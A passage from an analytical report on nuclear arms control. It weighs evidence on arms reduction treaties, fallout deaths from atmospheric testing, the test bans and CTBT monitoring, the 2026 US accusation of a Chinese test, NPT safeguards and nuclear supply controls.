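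Kroenig's 52 cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a single crisis can supply several cases with related outcomes. Nuclear superiority is also hard to separate from other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, but it also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, argue that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters, rather than whether it is the larger one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that crises differ in how they work, which helps explain why results change with the choice of cases, statistical model and coding.

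Even if Kroenig is right, his finding is a weak argument against START or New START, because it concerns the relative size of two arsenals and those treaties set equal limits for both countries. It is more relevant to unilateral cuts, or to cuts by two countries while a third builds up, as China is doing now. The finding is also about who wins crises, not whether crises lead to war. If superiority helps a state win by making it more willing to risk nuclear war, giving up that superiority might make the state lose more crises but act more cautiously.

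### Which term did each measure change?

The cuts lowered the severity of an all-out war between the United States and Russia, though probably by less than 83 percent. They did little to lower the severity of a small war, which would use only a fraction of the remaining weapons. The evidence on probability is weaker, but it suggests that measures that removed particular dangers helped more than reductions in the total number of weapons.

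| Measure | Probability of war | Severity of war | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Little change, as it did not limit multiple warheads | Rose under the treaty, but probably would have risen without it | Medium |
| ABM Treaty | Perhaps lower, if it reassured each side that it could retaliate | Perhaps lower, by removing a reason to build more warheads | Low |
| INF Treaty | Lower, because leaders in Europe and Moscow had more warning | Little change, since other weapons could hit the same targets | Medium |
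| 1991 initiatives | Lower, with fewer weapons near a battlefield and fewer missiles on alert | Lower for a war in Europe | Medium |
| START I and New START | Unclear, as both still allowed multiple warheads on silo missiles | Lower for an all-out war | Medium |
| US silo missiles reduced to one warhead each | Lower, because they became less attractive targets | Little change | Medium |
| US stockpile cut of 2003–2009 | Little change | Slightly lower, mainly by leaving fewer weapons in reserve | Low |

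Among negotiated cuts, the INF Treaty most plausibly lowered the probability of war, even though it eliminated only a small part of the American and Soviet arsenals. The much larger American cut of 2003–2009 probably lowered it less, because it did little to change the forces that were ready for use in a crisis.

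## What did the nuclear test bans achieve?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the easiest nuclear agreement to evaluate, because scientists could measure the harm from fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion leaves in the air and that later settles on the ground. They tracked fallout in air, soil, milk and children's teeth before and after the treaty. The later treaty to ban all tests is much harder to judge, because it has never entered into force and the current dispute is about an explosion that may not have happened.

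### How fallout reached people

Between 1945 and 1980, governments carried out 543 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Their combined yield was 440 megatons, equal to about 29,000 Hiroshima bombs. These figures come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a report by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). The 25 largest tests produced nearly two-thirds of the yield.

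Rain soon washed most of the debris from small explosions out of the lower atmosphere. Large hydrogen bombs threw debris into the stratosphere, where it spread around the world before coming down over months or years. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so most of it decayed before it could return. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so most of it lasted until it fell. UNSCEAR estimates from its model that about 90 percent of the strontium that reached the ground came from the stratosphere.

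Strontium from fallout landed on pasture, passed into cows' milk, and ended up in people's bones and teeth because it behaves chemically like calcium. Plants also took it up through their roots for years, so food stayed contaminated after the fallout had slowed.

Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which becomes part of the carbon dioxide that plants absorb. Even hydrogen bombs designed to produce little other fallout made carbon-14. It gives each person a tiny dose, but its half-life is about 5,700 years, so the doses will continue for hundreds of generations.

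### The peak of 1963

UNSCEAR estimated in 1982 that the average radiation dose from fallout peaked at 0.14 millisieverts in 1963 and had dropped almost tenfold by 1979. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so fallout added roughly 6 percent at its peak. The 1963 peak fits the timing of the tests, since governments exploded more megatons in 1961 and 1962 than in any other years, and much of the debris took a year or more to come down.

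People near the test sites received far more radiation than the average. IPPNW (2024), an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, lists sites in the Marshall Islands, Algeria, Kazakhstan and western China, and on Western Shoshone land in Nevada, among others. Authorities often evacuated residents late or not at all, and did not tell them how the tests could harm them.

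The best-known measurements of strontium came from St Louis, Missouri, where in 1958 a group of scientists and other residents began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Baby teeth form before birth and in the first months of life, so they record the strontium in the mother's and baby's diets at that time. The survey collected about 300,000 teeth, and those from children born in 1963 contained about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those from children born in 1950. This showed that fallout was getting into children far from any test site, but not that it was making them ill.

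### How many people did fallout kill?

UNSCEAR's report gives doses, not deaths. To get from one to the other, researchers usually assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum:

**deaths = average dose × number of people × risk per unit of dose**

The usual estimate of the risk of death from radiation is about 5 percent per sievert. In 1963 the world had about 3.2 billion people, so at that rate the year's average dose of 0.00014 sieverts would eventually cause about 22,000 deaths. UNSCEAR has since advised against estimating deaths by multiplying very small doses by very large populations, because nobody can check whether the risk at such low doses is that high, or whether it exists at all.

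For the United States alone, *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* puts the total dose from five radioactive substances, mainly carbon-14 and caesium-137, at 66,000 person-sieverts (the average dose times the number of people). By the same formula, that implies about 3,300 deaths. This estimate excludes the Nevada tests, which gave Americans a somewhat larger dose. A broader American government study, which the National Academies reviewed in 2003, suggested about 11,000 deaths from all atmospheric tests.

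Estimates of deaths can be much higher if they cover a longer period. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, added up the effects of carbon-14 over thousands of years and calculated that each megaton would eventually kill about 10,000 people.

In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, the economist Meyers (2021) looked for extra deaths in American death records instead of using the formula. Fallout from Nevada reached different counties in different years, depending largely on where it rained as the cloud passed over. Meyers identified the first year in which each county received a large amount of iodine-131, then compared its death rate with that of counties that had not yet received as much. After the fallout arrived, death rates rose for four or five years and then began to decline. Over about ten years, this added up to 359,600 extra deaths,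 about 80,900 of them from cancer. Deaths from road accidents and influenza, which fallout should not affect, did not change noticeably.

A second model in the same paper, based on average fallout over five-year periods, gives between 87,700 and 279,900 deaths, depending on the details. An earlier draft, Meyers (2017), gave 330,000 to 441,000.

The highest of the 2021 estimates is more than 30 times the government study's figure, even though it covers only the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958. One possible explanation is that counties with heavy fallout, many of them in the Great Plains and the Midwest, differed from the others in some way that Meyers's controls missed. Another is that low doses are far more harmful than radiation scientists think, and in ways other than cancer. The first seems more likely, because more than three-quarters of the extra deaths in the main model were not from cancer,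 and radiation at these doses has no well-established way of causing so many other deaths so quickly. The paper is still a reason to treat 11,000 as uncertain, since that figure depends on the assumed risk per unit of dose.

Meyers also estimates that the treaty saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives. Underground explosions in Nevada after 1963 had about 34 times the yield of the earlier atmospheric ones, so he multiplied the deaths from the earlier tests by 34. The same calculation with the government's figure of 11,000 deaths gives at most about 380,000 lives saved. Even that is probably too high because, as Meyers acknowledges, moving underground probably let the United States test larger weapons, and public opposition might have ended atmospheric testing anyway.

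### From moratorium to treaty

Public alarm grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice its expected yield. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next year, the United Nations set up a scientific committee on the effects of radiation, UNSCEAR. According to the UN Environment Programme's guide *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), the committee's first report provided the scientific basis for negotiating the 1963 treaty.

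In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They relied on parallel promises, not a treaty. France, which had made no such promise, carried out its first test in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

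The negotiators, meanwhile, could not agree on underground tests. Seismometers could detect many of these tests but could not always distinguish an explosion from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet government regarded inspections as cover for spying. American negotiators at first asked for about 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered no more than three.

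Tests in the air, in space and under water did not raise this problem, because other countries could detect them from outside Soviet territory. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning only those three kinds of test. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow within two weeks, and it entered into force that October.

The gap between three inspections and seven was probably not the only obstacle to a full ban. Weapons designers in both countries wanted to keep testing, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on the understanding that a vigorous underground programme would continue.

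### Testing moved underground

The Arms Control Association's tally of nuclear tests shows how little the treaty reduced their number:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain, France and China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |
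| 1968 | 56 | 17 | 6 | 79 |

Governments carried out about 44 nuclear tests a year from 1964 to 1996, compared with about 36 a year from 1951 to 1958. The total did fall sharply from its 1962 level, but that year was exceptional because both superpowers were catching up after the moratorium. Most of the later tests were underground. They let designers develop warheads small enough to put several on one missile, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

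France and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Both stopped without joining it, which supports the view that public pressure would eventually have ended atmospheric testing anyway. But if the superpowers had also kept testing for another 11 to 17 years, fallout would probably have risen above its 1963 peak. An earlier moratorium based on parallel promises had collapsed within three years. None of the treaty's three original parties has deliberately tested in the atmosphere since it took effect.

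In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The historian Michael Krepon writes in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of Arms Control Wonk articles, that the US Senate had still not approved the treaty in the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. The two governments found a practical answer in 1988, when each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its main test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty took effect in 1990.

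### A complete ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction, are still legal.

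The Partial Test Ban needed only three ratifications to enter into force, while the CTBT needs 44, one from each country on a list of those that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia insisted on this rule so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside the treaty while others gave up testing. In practice, it gave each of the 44 a veto. The US signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

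Russia became the ninth missing state in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. It remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations. The withdrawal had little legal effect because the treaty was not in force, but Russia lost the credit of having ratified a treaty that the United States had not.

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already operates most of the planned monitoring network. It uses four technologies:

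| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves travelling through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, xenon gas |

Seismic stations can locate an underground explosion within hours and estimate its size, but chemical explosives can produce similar waves. Radioactive xenon is better proof that an explosion was nuclear, though it has to leak out of the rock and drift to a station before it decays.

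The monitoring network's seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, registered magnitude 4.1, when the network was only partly built and the yield was probably below a kiloton. The last, in 2017, registered 6.1. The network found xenon that clearly matched a test only in 2006 and 2013, and in 2013 the gas took almost two months to appear. North Korea also announced all six tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a government tried to hide.

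### The alleged Chinese test

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He later said that Russia and China were testing secretly. Vladimir Putin responded by meeting with senior officials to discuss restarting Russian tests, The Cipher Brief reported. The American energy secretary and the head of the agency that would carry out any tests both thought resuming them was not feasible, according to a CNN report cited in the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*.

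The United States made a more specific accusation on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves it produces.

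The CTBTO replied that its network had found no event on that date matching a nuclear explosion. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, added that the network could detect tests of about 500 tons and above, according to *Pale teške optužbe, SAD okrivio Kinu da radi u tajnosti* in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list.

Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at the Lop Nur test site, and that the signal matched neither an earthquake nor mining. That magnitude implies ground motion about one-twentieth as strong as that from North Korea's smallest test. Floyd confirmed that the station had recorded two small events, 12 seconds apart, but said the data were insufficient to determine their cause. The National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports both statements. China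 called the accusation unfounded and a pretext for new American tests. Yeaw countered that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site, Newsday reported.

American officials now put the alleged test's yield at 10 tons, about one-fiftieth of what the network can reliably detect. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size, but its monitors cannot detect the smallest ones. Limits on AI training could have the same problem. If the treaty were in force, its members could request an on-site inspection at short notice. Without that option, the public evidence neither confirms nor rules out a test, and the American government has not released any other evidence it may have. To improve its own detection, the United States has also run an experiment that used conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear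 test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

### Quiet talks in 2026

While their governments argued in public, American and Chinese officials privately discussed the allegation and China's growing arsenal on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026). In October, Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* carried a CNN report that the two countries had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites. One source said that China had raised the idea first, proposing visits to weapons laboratories, and that the United States was open to including test sites.

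Kimball (2026) reports in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* that Chinese officials denied proposing any such visits. The United States, Britain and France had publicly called in May for talks on better ways to monitor tests of any yield. But on 8 October Yeaw presented the American case at the United Nations in a way several diplomats found confrontational, and the American mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

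On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement included no steps to manage those risks. Visits to test sites would be a modest first step, and the measurements of 1988 are a precedent for such cooperation between governments that had little trust in each other.

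### How strong is the norm?

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the CTBT opened for signature in September 1996. By the Arms Control Association's method of counting, there have been ten confirmed tests since then: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea. None of these three countries had signed the treaty. The last test was in September 2017, and the nine years after it are the longest period without a confirmed test since 1945.

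In *The CTBT at 30*, Kimball (2026) calls the treaty one of the most successful nonproliferation agreements of the nuclear age. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, but considerable evidence supports his claim. India and Pakistan have not signed the treaty, yet neither has tested since 1998, which suggests that countries outside the treaty also face political pressure not to test.

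Some of the restraint would probably have happened without the bans. The United States has data from more than 1,000 tests, and its laboratories use computer simulations and subcritical experiments to maintain old warheads. It would gain relatively little from testing again and might lose if China did the same. China has carried out only 45 known tests, so it has more to learn from testing, yet it has built hundreds of new warheads without a confirmed test. Its restraint is therefore better evidence that the norm against testing matters. Even if the American accusation that China secretly set off a 10-ton explosion is true, the small size and the effort to hide it would suggest that China considered the consequences of testing openly too serious.

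Critics have a stronger case that the treaty's meaning is unclear. *#WTH A new nuclear arms race?*, from the American newsletter What the Hell Is Going On, argues that the nuclear-armed states never agreed on exactly what the treaty prohibits. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and a US commission that included some of its supporters unanimously recommended agreeing on a definition. Yet Yeaw, while attacking the treaty at the UN, acknowledged that during the negotiations all five states had accepted the ban on any self-sustaining chain reaction. The more serious weakness is that nobody can verify compliance at very low yields, so one government can suspect another of a violation without being able to prove it.

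The norm has survived a Russian withdrawal, an American threat to test and an unresolved accusation against China. But it depends heavily on reciprocity. Trump justified his announcement by citing what he said other countries were doing, and Putin has said that Russia would test if the United States did. If any of the three tested openly, more tests would therefore probably follow, and China, which has tested the least, would have the most to learn from them.

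## Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep the number of nuclear-armed states low?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine "15 or 20 or 25 nations" having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, often credit it with keeping the number low.

The dates when countries first built nuclear weapons are a better guide to the treaty's effect than the gap between Kennedy's 25 nuclear states and today's nine, because Kennedy was warning of a danger rather than making a forecast. Six countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, counting Israel, which probably built its first around 1967. That is about one new nuclear state every four years since 1945. In the 58 years since the treaty opened, only India, South Africa (which later dismantled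 its weapons), Pakistan and North Korea have joined them, or about one every 15 years. The spread of nuclear weapons slowed around the time of the treaty, but it might have slowed anyway, because the countries with the strongest motives and the most advanced industries tended to build them first.

### The bargain

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear state. The main articles are:

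| Article | What it says |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states must not hand over nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear states to make them |
| II | Non-nuclear members must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear members must accept safeguards on their nuclear material |
| IV | All members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and should help each other to obtain it |
| VI | All members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament |
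| VIII | Members may meet every five years to review how the treaty is working |
| X | A member may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

This bargain is unequal. Non-nuclear members accept a ban and inspections, while Article VI sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to succeed. Gibbons (2021) describes the article as a watered-down answer to countries that had wanted a commitment to disarm. Argentina, which did not join until 1995, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

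### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the safeguards. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts of every movement. IAEA inspectors count the fuel rods, weigh and sample loose material, and compare the results with the accounts. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved anything. For each facility, they check the following sum:

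**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

At a power station, where the fuel comes in solid units, the count should match exactly. An exact match is harder at a plant that processes powders and liquids. If the plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1 percent, 10 kg could be missing without anyone being sure, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

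This method can only track material that a government has declared. Iraq, an NPT member, worked on nuclear weapons in secret, partly in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

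The IAEA's board responded by affirming that inspectors should check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the government says it is, and complete if there is no other material. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors better ways to look for hidden nuclear work. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

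More than 130 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary. Syria had not accepted it, and the IAEA largely missed a reactor there that Israel bombed in 2007. The agency also cannot punish a country that cheats. It can report the case to the UN Security Council, but other governments have to decide what to do.

### Why members would look better even if the treaty did nothing

Countries that never wanted the bomb had the least to lose by joining the NPT, so a simple comparison between members and non-members will make the treaty look effective even if it has no effect.

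Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and that half of them start a weapons programme whether or not they join the treaty. The other 80 countries all join, and so do 10 of the 20 that want nuclear weapons.

| | Countries | With a weapons programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 5 | 6% |
| Non-members | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Treaty members seem about nine times less likely to have a nuclear weapons programme, although the treaty has not stopped a single one. A fair test would compare members with non-members among only the 20 countries that want the bomb, and would correctly show no difference. But researchers cannot identify those countries, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

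CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of the same essay, points out that some governments that wanted the bomb joined under pressure and then found that inspections hindered them. A government with nuclear ambitions may also inherit a predecessor's signature and find that withdrawing would reveal its plans. In both situations the treaty restrains the country, but the membership list would look the same if it didn't.

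### The best statistical estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, as a proxy for its attitude to the treaty. They then matched country-years (one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1985) inside the treaty with similar ones outside it.

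In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Among 100 similar countries, about seven would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year without the treaty and about one would with it. The 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed were much less clear. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

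CSIS calls the 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it settles the matter. Matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a hidden wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A smaller one could still shrink it. There are also few weapons programmes to study, and because they are secret, historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. Reclassifying a handful of cases can change the results. CSIS therefore suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no statistical method could separate the treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining.

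The nearly sixfold difference probably overstates the treaty's effect, since any hidden reluctance to build the bomb would also have made countries more likely to join. Case histories provide some independent evidence of a real effect. North Korea, for example, left the treaty three years before its first test, which suggests it found membership an obstacle.

### Pressure from an ally

Some of the countries most likely to build the bomb depended on the United States for their defence. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among those that the United States coerced or persuaded into giving up nuclear programmes.

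South Korea is the best-documented case. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* explains that South Korea began a nuclear programme with possible military uses after the United States weakened its security guarantee to the country during the war in Indochina. President Park Chung-hee reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Henry Kissinger that the National Security Archive (2017) published. South Korea also tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel.

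The Ford administration blocked that purchase with French and Canadian help (History News Network, *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*). The United States also threatened to end the alliance, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. In return for South Korean restraint, Ford promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. The issue seems to have ended only in 1981, when the Reagan administration pledged to maintain troop levels and South Korea redirected its nuclear research to civilian purposes (The Diplomat, *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear*, 2023).

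South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, in the middle of this dispute, so membership alone did not end the programme. Taiwan was also a member when it did secret nuclear work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, and the United States then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have supplied plutonium.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

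*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear programmes, although sanctions have not halted programmes already under way. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by passing laws that cut off aid to countries seeking sensitive nuclear technology. Governments that depended heavily on American aid or trade could see what they would lose and never began. The United States therefore imposed sanctions mostly on governments that had already decided to accept the losses, which helps explain why sanctions have a poor reputation for stopping nuclear programmes.

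Selection therefore makes the NPT look more effective than it was, because the countries that joined were willing to forgo nuclear weapons, but it makes sanctions look less effective, because their successes don't appear in the record.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller, *Nicholas Miller*. The profile also reports that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain. The timing fits Miller's theory, but NPT membership was also growing in those years, so the drop alone cannot show whether dependence on the United States or NPT membership mattered more.

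### Superpower cooperation

American pressure would have been less effective if the Soviet Union had offered to help the countries the United States was trying to stop. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that the superpowers worked together because both had seen proliferation disrupt their alliances. France built its own arsenal and left NATO's military command, while China broke with Moscow and tested a bomb in 1964. Each superpower then restrained its own allies, confident that the other was doing the same.

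In this model, the superpowers can coerce only a few countries into complying, so most must comply because they benefit from the bargain. The model implies that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Coe and Vaynman find support for the model's other predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks they give too little weight to the wider Cold War. Maddux (2017) reports in *Article Review Forum 68* that Nuti puts more emphasis on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and on the approaching balance between the American and Soviet arsenals, which made both governments want to stabilise Europe. Nuti accepts that the superpowers cooperated but disagrees about why. The treaty's survival after the Cold War is a harder problem for the theory. France and China joined in 1992, and the members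 extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

### Countries that no longer wanted the bomb

Some governments gave up nuclear weapons because they no longer saw a use for them. South Africa built six in secret while it was fighting Cuban and Angolan forces and feared Soviet influence in the region. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and President F. W. de Klerk was preparing to end apartheid and his country's isolation. He had the weapons dismantled, and South Africa then joined the NPT in 1991. The treaty cannot have caused the decision to disarm, but it gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed, because IAEA inspectors could check its records and remaining uranium.

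It is often hard to tell whether a state went without nuclear weapons because of outside pressure or because it had little desire for them. Bell counts Sweden as an American success, for instance, but many Swedish politicians opposed the bomb, and the armed forces had other uses for the money.

None of these explanations rules out an effect of the treaty. Inspections made cheating easier to discover, and the treaty gave the United States and other governments a legal reason to object that did not depend on their own interests. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states lower, mainly by making pressure easier to apply. In South Korea and Taiwan, though, it would probably have failed without that pressure.

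### A third review conference without a document

The treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, as in 2015 and 2022. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight over four weeks but never put it to a decision because he saw there was no consensus.

The main dispute was over a sentence stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". As Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Viet had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected.

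The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but they worked together to weaken the text on disarmament. Earlier drafts had criticised the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a successor to New START, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft called only for dialogue that might help future arms control. Russia, China and Iran blocked even a last attempt to agree on improving the review process (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

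The results of the treaty's review conferences have had little connection with which countries joined or left. Only four of the 11 conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, have produced an agreed review. South Africa, France and China all joined within two years of the failed 1990 conference, and North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years after the successful one in 2000. A final document needs the consent of every government taking part, so a single dispute can block it, but the treaty's obligations stay in force either way. This history suggests that Viet's description of a third failure as "disastrous for this regime" is too strong.

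### Why members stay

The treaty has 191 parties, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. A country that does not want nuclear weapons gives up little by joining and gains some assurance about its neighbours. If a country that might want them left, it would attract immediate suspicion, and possibly sanctions or an attack. Gibbons adds that the treaty has helped create a strong norm against acquiring the bomb, so the governments still pursuing it have mostly been ones that also broke other international rules.

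Members of the treaty also seem more likely to keep their promises when they see few others breaking theirs. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds evidence of this in Japan's deliberations and in statistics on weapons programmes. If violations became common, more members could break their promises too.

Many members are angry about the lack of disarmament, and Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its Article VI obligations. Yet membership kept growing in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the world's arsenals were growing too. This suggests that most countries stay because they benefit from their neighbours' restraint, rather than because they expect the nuclear powers to disarm soon. Members also lost leverage in 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely and they could no longer threaten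 to let it expire.

The dispute over Iran is more dangerous to the treaty than the missing document. The IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and two nuclear-armed states have bombed facilities that were under safeguards. Other members could conclude that cheating is possible, or that accepting inspections does not protect them from attack.

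## Why did controls on nuclear supply slow some states but not stop Pakistan and North Korea?

A government that decides to build nuclear weapons needs fissile material, whatever treaties it has signed. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes a large industrial effort. Exporting governments therefore use supply controls to try to keep certain countries from acquiring the plants that make fissile material, or at least to make those plants slower and more expensive to build.

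A country can get fissile material by enriching uranium, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, as SIPRI explains. Enrichment and reprocessing also have civilian uses, so exporters cannot simply ban trade in the technology.

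### India's test and the suppliers' group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The following year seven supplier governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on export rules. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members.

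The group's "trigger list" covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Exporting one triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. In 1992, members agreed to sell these items to non-nuclear states only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. That year, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group also added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools. The United States now controls exports of advanced AI chips in a similar way. Under the dual-use guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, suppliers should consider whether the buyer has made secret or illegal purchases before and whether its government could stop someone from passing the goods on.

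None of this is legally binding in a country until its government writes it into national law, which can take years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), an American export rule, put into effect some decisions the group had made as early as 2005.

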